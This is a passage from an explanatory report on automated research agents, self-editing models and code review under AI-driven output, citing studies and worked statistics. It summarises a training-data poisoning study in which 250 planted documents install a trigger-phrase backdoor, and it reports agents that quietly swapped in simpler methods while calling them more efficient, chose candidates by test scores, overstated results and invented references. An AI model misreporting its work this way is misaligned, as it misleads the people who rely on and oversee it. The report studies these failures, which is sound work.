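| Passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

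Training on the passage alone made almost no difference. Adding the model's own notes helped a lot, and two rounds of the outer loop improved those notes. With one passage at a time, the improved notes scored only 0.7 points higher than notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, so the improvement over the model's own earlier notes is the stronger result.

In a second experiment, the model chose how to transform its training examples and which training settings to use for ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. But the researchers used only eight test puzzles and tried five self-edits on each, so the rise was from 8 successes in 40 attempts to 29. They had picked these puzzles because the model could solve them with the right settings. Settings designed by people solved all eight, so on this test the model still chose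 less well than people did.

SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones, and each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. Someone also has to supply questions for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while it can still see the passage. This would make the method easier to scale, but it would remove the independent test. A model that misread the passage could put the same mistake into both its self-edit and the answers to its questions, so its wrong answers would be marked correct.

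SEAL is far from choosing freely what to learn. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that collects new data. In both projects, self-edits can contain only training data and settings, and people decide in advance how the model is updated.

### Research agents

A research agent starts with a question and access to a search engine. It writes a query, receives a ranked list of results, opens some of them, and uses what it reads to write the next query. An early choice can affect everything that follows, because the first document the agent reads may supply the search terms for the rest. The output is a set of documents and usually a report that cites them.

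Users can see little of this selection. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) lists many things that affect it, including paywalls, the order of the search results, how far down the list the model goes, and whether it uses the full text or just the abstract. Older books are especially likely to be left out, although they often contain a field's founding work. The researchers call the result a "bias of ignorance." Nobody considered the missing papers, so a reviewer has no decision to question, as there would be if a paper had been judged and wrongly rejected.

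### Why self-chosen data mislead

Data chosen this way no longer represent the world. If the radiologist labels the 1,000 X-rays on which the model's predictions were least certain, 40% of them might show disease even though the rate among all patients is 2%. If every X-ray had a known, nonzero chance of selection, statisticians can correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to those less likely to be chosen. But the highest-entropy rule gives many X-rays no chance of selection, and weighting can't recover information about images that nobody labelled.

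A second problem is that a learner rarely retries an option it has dismissed. Suppose treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B succeeds 50% of the time. A learner tries each treatment once and from then on always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. The chance that A fails its first trial and B succeeds is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. A's recorded success rate is then 0%, and B's will always stay above zero because it includes a success, so the learner never tries A again. Ties after the first round can also end this way, so the total chance of settling on the worse treatment is higher than 20%.

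More data do not fix this, because all the new data are about B. Further trials correct the learner's estimate of B's success rate from 100% to about 50%, but its estimate for A stays at 0%. A reviewer could find every entry in the learner's records accurate and still approve the wrong treatment.

An *upper-confidence-bound rule* repairs this by giving each option credit for what the learner does not yet know. In a standard version, the learner picks the treatment with the highest value of

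*m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *m* is the treatment's success rate so far, *n* is how many times the learner has tried it, and *t* is the total number of trials so far. In the unlucky case above, the learner still picks B next. But each trial of B increases *t* while A's *n* stays at 1, so A's score keeps rising. Even if B succeeds in all of its first five trials, its score is then 1 + √(2 ln 6 / 5), or about 1.85, while A's is √(2 ln 6), or about 1.89. The seventh trial therefore goes to A, at the latest.

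The drawback is that the learner keeps returning to B too, even after B looks worse. The usual guarantee for this rule limits the expected number of trials on the worse option to about 8 ln *T* / *d*² in a run of *T* trials, where *d* is the difference in success rates. In a million trials with a difference of 0.1, the limit is about 11,000 trials of B, or 1,100 lost successes. The first learner has at least a 20% chance of losing about 100,000 successes, so it loses at least 20,000 on average. But the guarantee is no use for a run of 1,000 trials, because the limit is then larger than the run. Balancing the two scores suggests that roughly a quarter of those trials would go to B, which is a serious drawback if the trials are patients.

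The same repair is difficult to apply to a research agent. The rule needs a list of options and a clear success or failure after each trial, but an agent has no list of the papers it failed to find and may never learn whether a paper was worth reading. Developers could make the agent open a few low-ranked results at random, but this would take extra time and still miss anything the search engine did not return.

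### What research agents pick

Lahlou and colleagues compared how a model and a team of researchers pick papers for a literature review. With help from several language models, they collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Two of the researchers rated every paper and agreed on the 31 most relevant. Claude also rated the papers, and six of its top 31 were on the researchers' list. Two random picks of 31 would share about three or four, so Claude and the researchers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

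Claude then wrote a review from each list, using the same prompt. The review of its own picks followed the field's mainstream theory and was politically neutral. The review of the researchers' picks, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, was critical and focused on power and colonial history. Nobody had asked for either slant. The first review also called for future research on power and the Global South, but the second cited existing work on those subjects. An agent that chose its next project from the first review could easily try to fill a gap that didn't exist.

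Good selection was not enough to produce a good review, because Claude left out 11 of the 31 papers the researchers had assigned. One researcher spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing papers, longer than it would normally take to draft a review from existing notes. The lead author also knew of a relevant theory outside the mainstream but did not mention it, to see whether the process would find it. It did not, and he had to add it himself.

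The researchers' list was not necessarily the right one. Their separate ratings agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between a researcher and a model was lower, at −0.01 and 0.17 in the two pairs they reported. The review of the researchers' picks was also distorted, because it criticised the mainstream theory without explaining it. In addition, this was one comparison on one topic, and the researchers judged their own work. It does show that two competent-looking reviews can give readers very different ideas of the same field, and that someone who read only one would have no obvious reason to suspect this.

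Other studies find problems with the quality and range of sources. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) tested research tools from Google and OpenAI on surveys of language processing research. Both tools did poorly at identifying the more valuable papers. They often relied on survey papers instead of the original research, and used social media sites such as Facebook and Reddit as sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that Gemini and Grok used the fewest distinct websites of the systems compared. It also linked a wider range of sources to greater credibility and less political bias.

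There is also evidence that early results have too much influence, as they did in the two-treatment example. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the order of documents on an agent's first page of search results. The order affected final answers more when agents had to search for and open documents themselves than when they received all the evidence in full at the start. This suggests that searching contributes to the problem, along with how the model weighs evidence.

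Reading more documents may not make a system's claims better supported. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested the citations in reports by 14 models. For models from the leading companies, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for two of the models, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were relevant more than 92% of the time, so Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to how the models combine information, not to their choice of sources.

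That seems right about the falling scores, but it doesn't show that the agent chose its sources well. A relevant page can still be one-sided, and the test did not look for better pages the agent had missed. The scoring was also strict. Even a true claim failed if the source did not mention it, and each citation was assumed to cover every uncited sentence before it in the passage. Another language model did the judging, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a different benchmark that put citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, so the rate of unsupported claims depends a lot on the test. The drop with more searching is harder to attribute to the scoring, at least for GPT-5.4, because the same scoring applied at every depth.

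### Planted documents

Besides incomplete or poorly chosen sources, a system that learns from the open web may take in documents that someone planted to change its behaviour. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models harder to affect because they train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether more clean training data protects a model from planted documents. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of these documents. In the main experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response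 to a particular phrase, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Adding clean data therefore gave little protection, and anyone reading a random sample of the training data would almost certainly miss the planted documents.

The behaviours in the study were narrow, and producing gibberish does little harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that attackers have more trouble getting documents into the training data than producing enough of them. The researchers also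 fixed the training data in advance, so they did not test a system that picks its own sources. Such a system might screen out planted documents, or it might be easier to target if its choices are predictable.

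## How automated research reaches wrong conclusions

An automated research system can read the right papers and still draw the wrong conclusion from its own experiments. Suppose one reports that a new training method raises an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 84%. Each stage of the work, from hypothesis to manuscript, can introduce a different error.

1. *Comparison.* The system sets up the old method badly, so the 80% is too low. With proper settings, the old method would also have reached 84%. This is a weak baseline.
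2. *Data.* Some of the test images also appear in the training data, so the classifier has already seen the answers.
3. *Code.* The program runs but carries out a different method from the one in the hypothesis. The 84% may be real, but the new method did not produce it.
4. *Selection.* The system tries 20 versions and reports only the best.
5. *References.* The manuscript cites a paper that does not exist as the source of the 80% figure.
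6. *Conclusion.* The system tested one set of photographs, but the manuscript claims an advance for images in general.

These errors can occur without stopping the program or making the manuscript look odd. They can also add up. For example, a weak baseline and a lucky run could each account for two of the four points.

### Comparisons, data and code

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper with little human help, using agents built on Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. Three attempts failed. At one point, the agents tested a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. Almost any method would have looked good against that baseline, so the comparison was meaningless.

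Another project called for combining a world model (a learned simulation of an environment) with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training hit the time limits after 1% of its steps. The coding agent then rewrote the script around a simpler, familiar method and described the change as more efficient. Trehan and Chopra call this *implementation drift*. It often happened when a task ran slowly, because the agent treated the delay as a bug and looked for something that would finish. Anyone who checks only whether the resulting code runs can mistake it for a success.

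People ended most of the failed experiments, so these errors did not reach a published paper. Four projects are too few to show how common such errors are.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They invented a puzzle, because existing ones might have been in the language models' training data. In the puzzle, a hidden rule determines whether a row of coloured shapes counts as "accept" or "reject." The researchers offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names and asked it to choose four. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever the order. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it had no information about difficulty. But when the researchers gave it the best previous score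 on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. A method tested mainly on easy datasets looks better than it is, whatever the reason for choosing them.

Luo and colleagues looked for leaked data by giving 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A classifier that had never seen the test labels could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test labels. But both systems sometimes used only part of the data or made up new data, and some of the papers did not mention this. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71%, above the 70% ceiling, and its code showed that it had tested on a subset, where a lucky score is more likely.

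Rerunning the code does not always reveal a mismatch with the paper. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published AI methods. They set aside 92, mostly because the data or the trained model was missing. For the other 96, Claude models suggested possible problems and three of the researchers verified them. They found at least one mismatch between the report and the code in 28 projects. Ten projects used a substantially different method from the one described, and seven leaked test data or answers into training or tuning.

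Rerunning the code reproduced the reported figures in 33 of the 96 projects, but eight of those 33 also had a mismatch. A check that only reran the code would have passed all eight. This may not matter to someone who only wants a program that scores well, as long as the score is sound, but a researcher who builds on the explanation would be relying on a supposedly successful method that nobody has tested. The figures in the other 63 projects are not necessarily wrong, because missing files and broken scripts can also prevent a rerun.

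### Selection and the price of a hypothesis

Correct code and clean data do not protect against selection. In a statistical test at the 5% level, an effect that does not exist still gives a positive result 5% of the time. If a system runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If an automated system runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is nearly 2 in 3. If the manuscript reports only the positive test, a reader will think the chance was 1 in 20. Reporting only the best score is misleading in the same way. If 20 versions of a classifier are equally good but their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

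Machine learning researchers should keep the test data for one final check. To see whether the two systems followed this practice, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left the other scores unchanged. Both systems' selection mechanisms favoured candidates with high test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak. The test score in the final paper is therefore likely to be too high.

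The harm also depends on how many of the hypotheses were true. The table assumes that a test at the 5% level has 80% power, meaning it detects 80% of the effects that exist. The last three rows all start from the same 10,000 hypotheses.

| Hypotheses and test | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hypotheses, 10% true, one test at 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
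| 10,000 hypotheses, 1% true, one test at 5% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| The same 10,000, with every positive retested on new data | 64 | 25 | 28% |
| The same 10,000, one test at 0.5%, same amount of data | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The same 10,000, one test at 0.5%, 70% more data | 80 | 50 | 38% |

A researcher whose experiments each take a month has good reason to test only the most plausible ideas. There is less reason to stop there when experiments are quick and cheap, and the extra ideas tested are usually less likely to be true. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a paper by The AI Scientist at about 15 dollars and reports that another system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours.

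The second row assumes the worst case, in which none of the 9,000 extra hypotheses is true. If they were as likely to be true as the first 1,000, there would be 450 false positives and 800 true positives, and the share of positive results that are false would stay at 36%. Testing more hypotheses therefore makes the average finding less reliable only if the extra ones are less likely to be true.

A system can try to prevent this by screening its ideas before testing them. *AutoResearch* (2026), by the company EvoMap, describes a system that generated about 2,584 ideas in a week. Its reviews cut these to about 355, and it ran about 22 experiments and counted about 14 ideas as validated. Under the table's assumptions, 14 positives from 22 tests would mean that around 78% of the tested ideas were true. The screening may be that good, but "validated" could also be an easier standard to meet than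 a positive test at the 5% level, and the figures are EvoMap's own.

Replication usually takes fewer resources than a stricter threshold. In the table, it adds 575 tests to the original 10,000, while a stricter threshold with the same power needs 70% more data for every test. Replication loses 16 true findings, because the retest also misses a fifth of real effects. It protects only against chance. If the data leaked or the code uses the wrong method, repeating the experiment with the same pipeline will probably give the same wrong answer, so a good replication should replace those parts too.

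Automated research can also reject true ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on two research questions taken from unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers, but the agents rejected these ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the negative results as substantial findings. In both runs, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

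A negative result from a test with low power is weak evidence against a hypothesis. If a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, a negative result from a test with 80% power lowers that chance to about 17%, while one from a test with 20% power lowers it only to about 46%.

The original researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, which could have lowered the scores. But a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran into nearly all of the same problems, which suggests that the failures were not specific to one model. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate.

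### What can go wrong in the writing

A sound experiment can still lead to a paper that makes false claims. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five automated research systems, one of which was their own. Each system ran three times on each of five computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions, and all used the same language model.

For each paper, the researchers reran the solution to see whether its score matched the one reported, and searched academic databases for every reference. Language models then voted on whether the code broke the task's rules and whether it matched the method section. The score check covers 12 papers per system, because scores on one of the five problems depend on hardware speed.

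| System | Scores that matched | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Method sections that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
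| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Invented references seem to be largely a fixable design problem. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, while the two systems with no invented references looked them up in a database first. The category is also broad enough to include a real article cited under the wrong title. All three of AutoResearchClaw's cases are the same entry for a 2013 article, which came from a file supplied with the system and appeared in three papers.

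Method descriptions that don't match the program may be harder to fix. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent could not see how the final program worked, so it made them up from records of the experiment. It might describe an elaborate search when the program used a simple rule.

The AI Scientist-v2 had a related problem with scores. The program it selected for one task scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment on a different version. Four of its seven mismatches came from mixing up stages like this. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four made the result look worse, so the problem may partly be poor record-keeping. A DeepScientist paper treated a cost as a score to maximise, so the worst result looked like the best.

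Some mismatches have causes other than false claims. AutoResearchClaw failed partly because the rerun lacked some helper files, used a different version of the scoring program, or varied randomly. Meng and colleagues also advise against comparing The AI Scientist-v2 with the others on rule-breaking and method descriptions, because its design did not fit the tasks. Its programs were often better than its papers, and one program tied for the best score on a task. Rerunning the code would have given a more accurate idea of the result than reading the manuscript.

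Overstatement often starts before the paper is written. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents judged experiments from other agents' reports instead of the raw logs. Those reports included the encouraging numbers and left out clear failures. When Claude wrote the papers, it claimed "seminal contributions" regardless of the results, and people had to tone down the claims. The one ScientistOne paper that failed the method check described a search guided by a language model, although the program never called one.

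People also overstate results. Meng and colleagues write that all the systems match or beat human experts on all five problems, but in their own figures three of the five systems do worse than the experts at reducing cloud transfer costs. None of these audits applied the same checks to a comparable set of human papers, so they cannot show that machines make more of these errors than people do.

### How far to trust the audits

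Several of the auditors have their own systems or tools to promote. Meng and colleagues work at Google, which built ScientistOne to meet the same standard the audit measures. EvoMap's own system also had the fewest confirmed problems in its audit, with 5 on an image-search task against 11 to 27 for its rivals. The difference was much smaller on a second task, with 4 problems against 5 to 8. Shen and colleagues use their 96 projects to argue for an auditing tool they built, which beat both alternatives they tried.

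This gives more reason to doubt the rankings than the individual errors. Anyone can look up a reference or rerun a program, and people at Google manually verified the cases flagged by the first three checks in the table, but only a sample of the judgements about method sections, which leave more room for interpretation. The tests by Luo and colleagues and the rejected papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* are useful for comparison because neither team entered its own research system.

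A reader who has only the manuscript will miss many of these faults. Luo and colleagues asked a language model whether a piece of automated research contained one of the faults they had studied. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is poor for a yes-or-no question, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. But outsiders often cannot get the logs, since most of the systems surveyed by Ding and colleagues had not released execution traces. Only 38% of the systems had any documented method of checking that a result was new, though two people coding the systems agreed less often about this than about released files.

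### Kosmos

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and an objective from a scientist and alternates between analysing data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. To measure its accuracy on different types of statement, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to test 102 statements from three of its reports with their own analysis or literature search. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

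| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretive statements, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but it is probably lower than the rate for the other types. Errors matter most in interpretations, because readers are more likely to act on an interpretation than on a single calculation. Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so about five would be wrong at the average accuracy rate. The company also chose the three reports, which it calls representative.

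Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos struggles with interpretation because it confuses statistical significance with scientific value. This confusion is more harmful because a run includes about 166 separate data analyses. If each tested for one nonexistent effect at the 5% significance level, about eight would come out positive by chance. The accuracy figures also don't measure whether Kosmos chose analyses worth doing. Separate runs may reach different discoveries, and the wording of the objective can change what a run investigates.

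Kosmos is nearly a year old, and newer systems do well on some narrower checks. For example, ScientistOne links the numbers in its papers to lines in the experiment log, and 98% of 639 numbers matched. This is good evidence that it copied the numbers correctly, but the check does not test whether the experiment was sound or the interpretation was right. An automated reviewer gave the same papers an average of only 2.3 out of 4 for soundness, although they scored higher than the other systems' papers.

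### Results with outside confirmation

Some automated findings have held up when checked against evidence the system did not have. In one test, Kosmos analysed data from mouse brains to find out why cooling protects them from injury. The human team that collected the data had not yet published its own analysis. Kosmos reached the same main conclusion as the team, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates of the largest changes were almost identical.

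Because both analyses used the same data, this agreement is stronger evidence that Kosmos analysed the data correctly than that the biological finding is true. In the same report, Kosmos overstated its conclusions by ruling out the possibility that the brains were making these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because they showed amounts at one moment and not rates of production.

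Kosmos also found that certain vulnerable neurons in ageing mice lose flippases, enzymes that help keep an "eat-me" signal on the inside of the cell membrane. It suggested that immune cells in the brain then remove those neurons. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern of gene activity, though weaker, in mouse data from another research group, and a similar trend in human brain samples from an early stage of Alzheimer's disease. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the first dataset. But these results do not show that losing the enzymes causes the neurons to be removed. Testing that would take an experiment that changes the enzymes and measures the effect on the neurons.

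*AutoResearch* describes a simpler success, in which a system caught its own error. Rules fixed in advance required the system to multiply two large matrices within 200 milliseconds, with the time varying by less than 20% between runs. Its first attempt was fast enough but too variable. The system traced the variation to having confused total processor time with elapsed time, and then measured a stable 3.4 milliseconds. Without the stability requirement, it could have reported the faulty figure.

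Trehan and Chopra's one completed project also passed some outside checks. It found that a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) can fail on models with stronger safety training. After one human review, three AI reviews and an audit of the code, it was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to a conference that required AI systems as first authors. These checks are weaker confirmation than a replication by another team, and a person had to intervene earlier in the project when the agents failed to notice defective output.

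Physical experiments can provide stronger confirmation because they test a prediction against something other than a model's judgement. Luo and colleagues describe a system called Robin that proposes drug treatments and refines its ideas using laboratory experiments that human researchers carry out. Ding and colleagues cite a mobile robot that searched for better catalysts by running the reactions itself, and the yeast robot Adam, which also recorded where its hypotheses came from.

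Such outside checks are rare among the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed. Of the nine that can run the whole research cycle on their own, seven check their results only by rerunning their own procedures, and one comes with a claim of success but no outside check. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, has external confirmation built into the cycle.

Even physical experiments need careful interpretation, because making a material confirms a prediction only if the researchers know which material they have made. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny raised doubts about whether it had identified them correctly.

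## Why human review falls behind

A person who closely reads the code and logs can catch many of an automated system's errors, but this takes time. Reviewers have less time for each piece of work when work arrives faster, and even a small rise in output can overwhelm them.

### Queues and bottlenecks

Suppose a team can review 40 changes a day on average. In the simplest model of a queue, which engineers call M/M/1, changes arrive at random, the team handles them one at a time, and some take longer than others. If λ changes arrive per day and the team can clear μ, the average change spends

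1 / (μ − λ)

days in the system, counting both the wait and the review. The formula holds only while λ is below μ.

| Arrivals per day | Capacity used | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.05 day |
| 36 | 90% | 0.25 day |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1 day |
| 50 | 125% | No limit; the backlog grows by 10 a day |

Raising arrivals from 36 to 39 is an increase of only 8%, but it makes the delay four times as long, because a team with almost no slack takes a long time to recover from a busy day. At 50 arrivals, the backlog keeps growing and reaches 200 changes after 20 working days. The whole team would need five days to clear it even if no more changes arrived.

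Real queues rarely grow forever, because people respond to them. Reviewers skim, authors abandon their changes, or managers let some through without review. The formula is therefore better at predicting when a team will have to give something up than how long its queue will get.

Review also limits how much a faster machine can help. Suppose review takes 20% of the time needed for a piece of work, and everything else becomes 10 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole job becomes

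1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times faster, and it can never become more than 5 times faster, however good the machines are. Review now takes up 71% of the remaining time. Halving the review time as well would raise the speed-up to about 5.6, which is more than infinitely fast machines could achieve on their own. So as the machines improve, a company has more to gain from cutting review, whether or not the review is finding errors.

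### When skipping the check pays

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why a firm might knowingly release work that nobody has checked. In the paper's model, the cost to automate a task is *i*/*K*, where *i* is how hard the task is for a machine and *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify the result is *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long it takes to learn whether the result is good, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. *t* is a few milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, but it verifies the result only if that costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to pay for a check.

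As *K* grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. But the cost to verify a task does not depend on *K* and changes only if wages, delays or experience change. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate while remaining too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone."

Deploying unverified work can be in a firm's interest even when checking it would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a check costs $500 and would prevent an expected $2,000 of harm. If the firm bears only 10% of the harm, the check saves it just $200, so it skips the check. It would pay for the check only if it had to bear more than 25% of the harm. This can happen without anyone being careless or mistaken, and a competitor that did check would have higher costs.

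The model also predicts that checking will become more expensive as people lose practice. Reviewers gain experience from routine work or from training on simulated cases, and they lose it at a steady rate. If automation removes half of the routine work and nobody adds training, experience eventually falls by half and the $500 check costs $1,000. However, the simplified version of the model assumes that reviewing adds nothing to experience. This is hard to accept, because people learn a lot from reading other people's work, and passing on knowledge is a common reason for code review. Experience might therefore decline more slowly than the model predicts.

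This argument is theoretical. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate either cost from data, and in their model the gap widens largely because the basic formula for verification leaves out computing power. They consider using AI to check AI, which makes checking cheaper, but they expect the two systems to miss some of the same errors. They also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. The model is most useful for identifying where firms are likely to skip review, namely where results take years to judge, experts are expensive, and the firm does not pay for the harm.

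In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray quotes Catalini comparing unverified work to technical debt that will eventually "come due." The size of that debt depends on how many errors the unverified work contains, which the model cannot determine.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year, with the help of AI. The firm did not limit their use of commercial coding tools. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

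The study estimated AI's effect on output using a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. For example, if an adopter went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be about 4, not 6. The design is staggered because developers started at different times, which helps separate the effect of AI from anything that affected the whole company at once.

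Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI use caused a rise of 1.46 times, but this is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

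The researchers also applied this design to some measures of review and quality, such as review time and the share of changes that undid earlier ones. The figures below, however, are company-wide trends, so they show what changed but cannot prove that AI caused it. In the table, review coverage is the share of pull requests that received any review of the given kind, and a substantive review is one in which a person wrote a comment.

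| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Human review coverage | 89% | 68% |
| Automated review coverage | about 19% | about 84% |
| Substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |

The totals suggest that reviewers were not doing less, even though the share of pull requests with a substantive review fell. For every 100 pull requests before the rise, there were 310 after it, and the number with a substantive review went from about 39 to about 65. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

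The waiting times fit the queue model, with people bypassing the queue. Among merged pull requests, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to completion rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. For those that got a substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because more changes were skipping the slow queue, some of them through AI review and automatic approval.

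Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the company's AI label were no less likely to get a human review, and after the mandate they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision. The fall in review coverage therefore looks more like the result of a general shortage of reviewing time than of misplaced trust in AI code, although the labelled pull requests may also have differed in difficulty in ways the comparison missed.

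### What happened to quality

The available measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company, and a developer's own share did not rise after they adopted AI. He and colleagues also found that, within one or two weeks of merging an AI-labelled change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, after adjusting for how busy they were. The differences were 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

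This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If lighter review had let through a lot of broken code, developers would have had to undo or repair much of it, and these figures would probably have risen. The evidence also makes it more plausible that some of the lost reviews had not been preventing many serious errors.

But developers revert only the faults they notice. The figures don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain or count security holes that nobody has found yet. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but without records from the company's issue tracker, nobody can tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes,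 which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

Invented but plausible error rates help to show how much harm these measures could miss. Suppose 5% of changes contain a defect, a human review finds 60% of the defects, and the changes that people skip are no safer than the rest. With 89% human coverage, the share of changes with an escaped defect is

5% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.89) ≈ 2.3%.

With 68% coverage, it is about 3.0%.

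Automated review could cancel this rise. If it independently finds a share *d* of the defects that people miss, and its coverage rises from 19% to 84%, the rate stays the same when

2.33 × (1 − 0.19*d*) = 2.96 × (1 − 0.84*d*),

which gives a *d* of about 31%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 changes before the rise and 3,100 after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 50 | 155 |
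| Escaped, without automated review | 23 | 92 |
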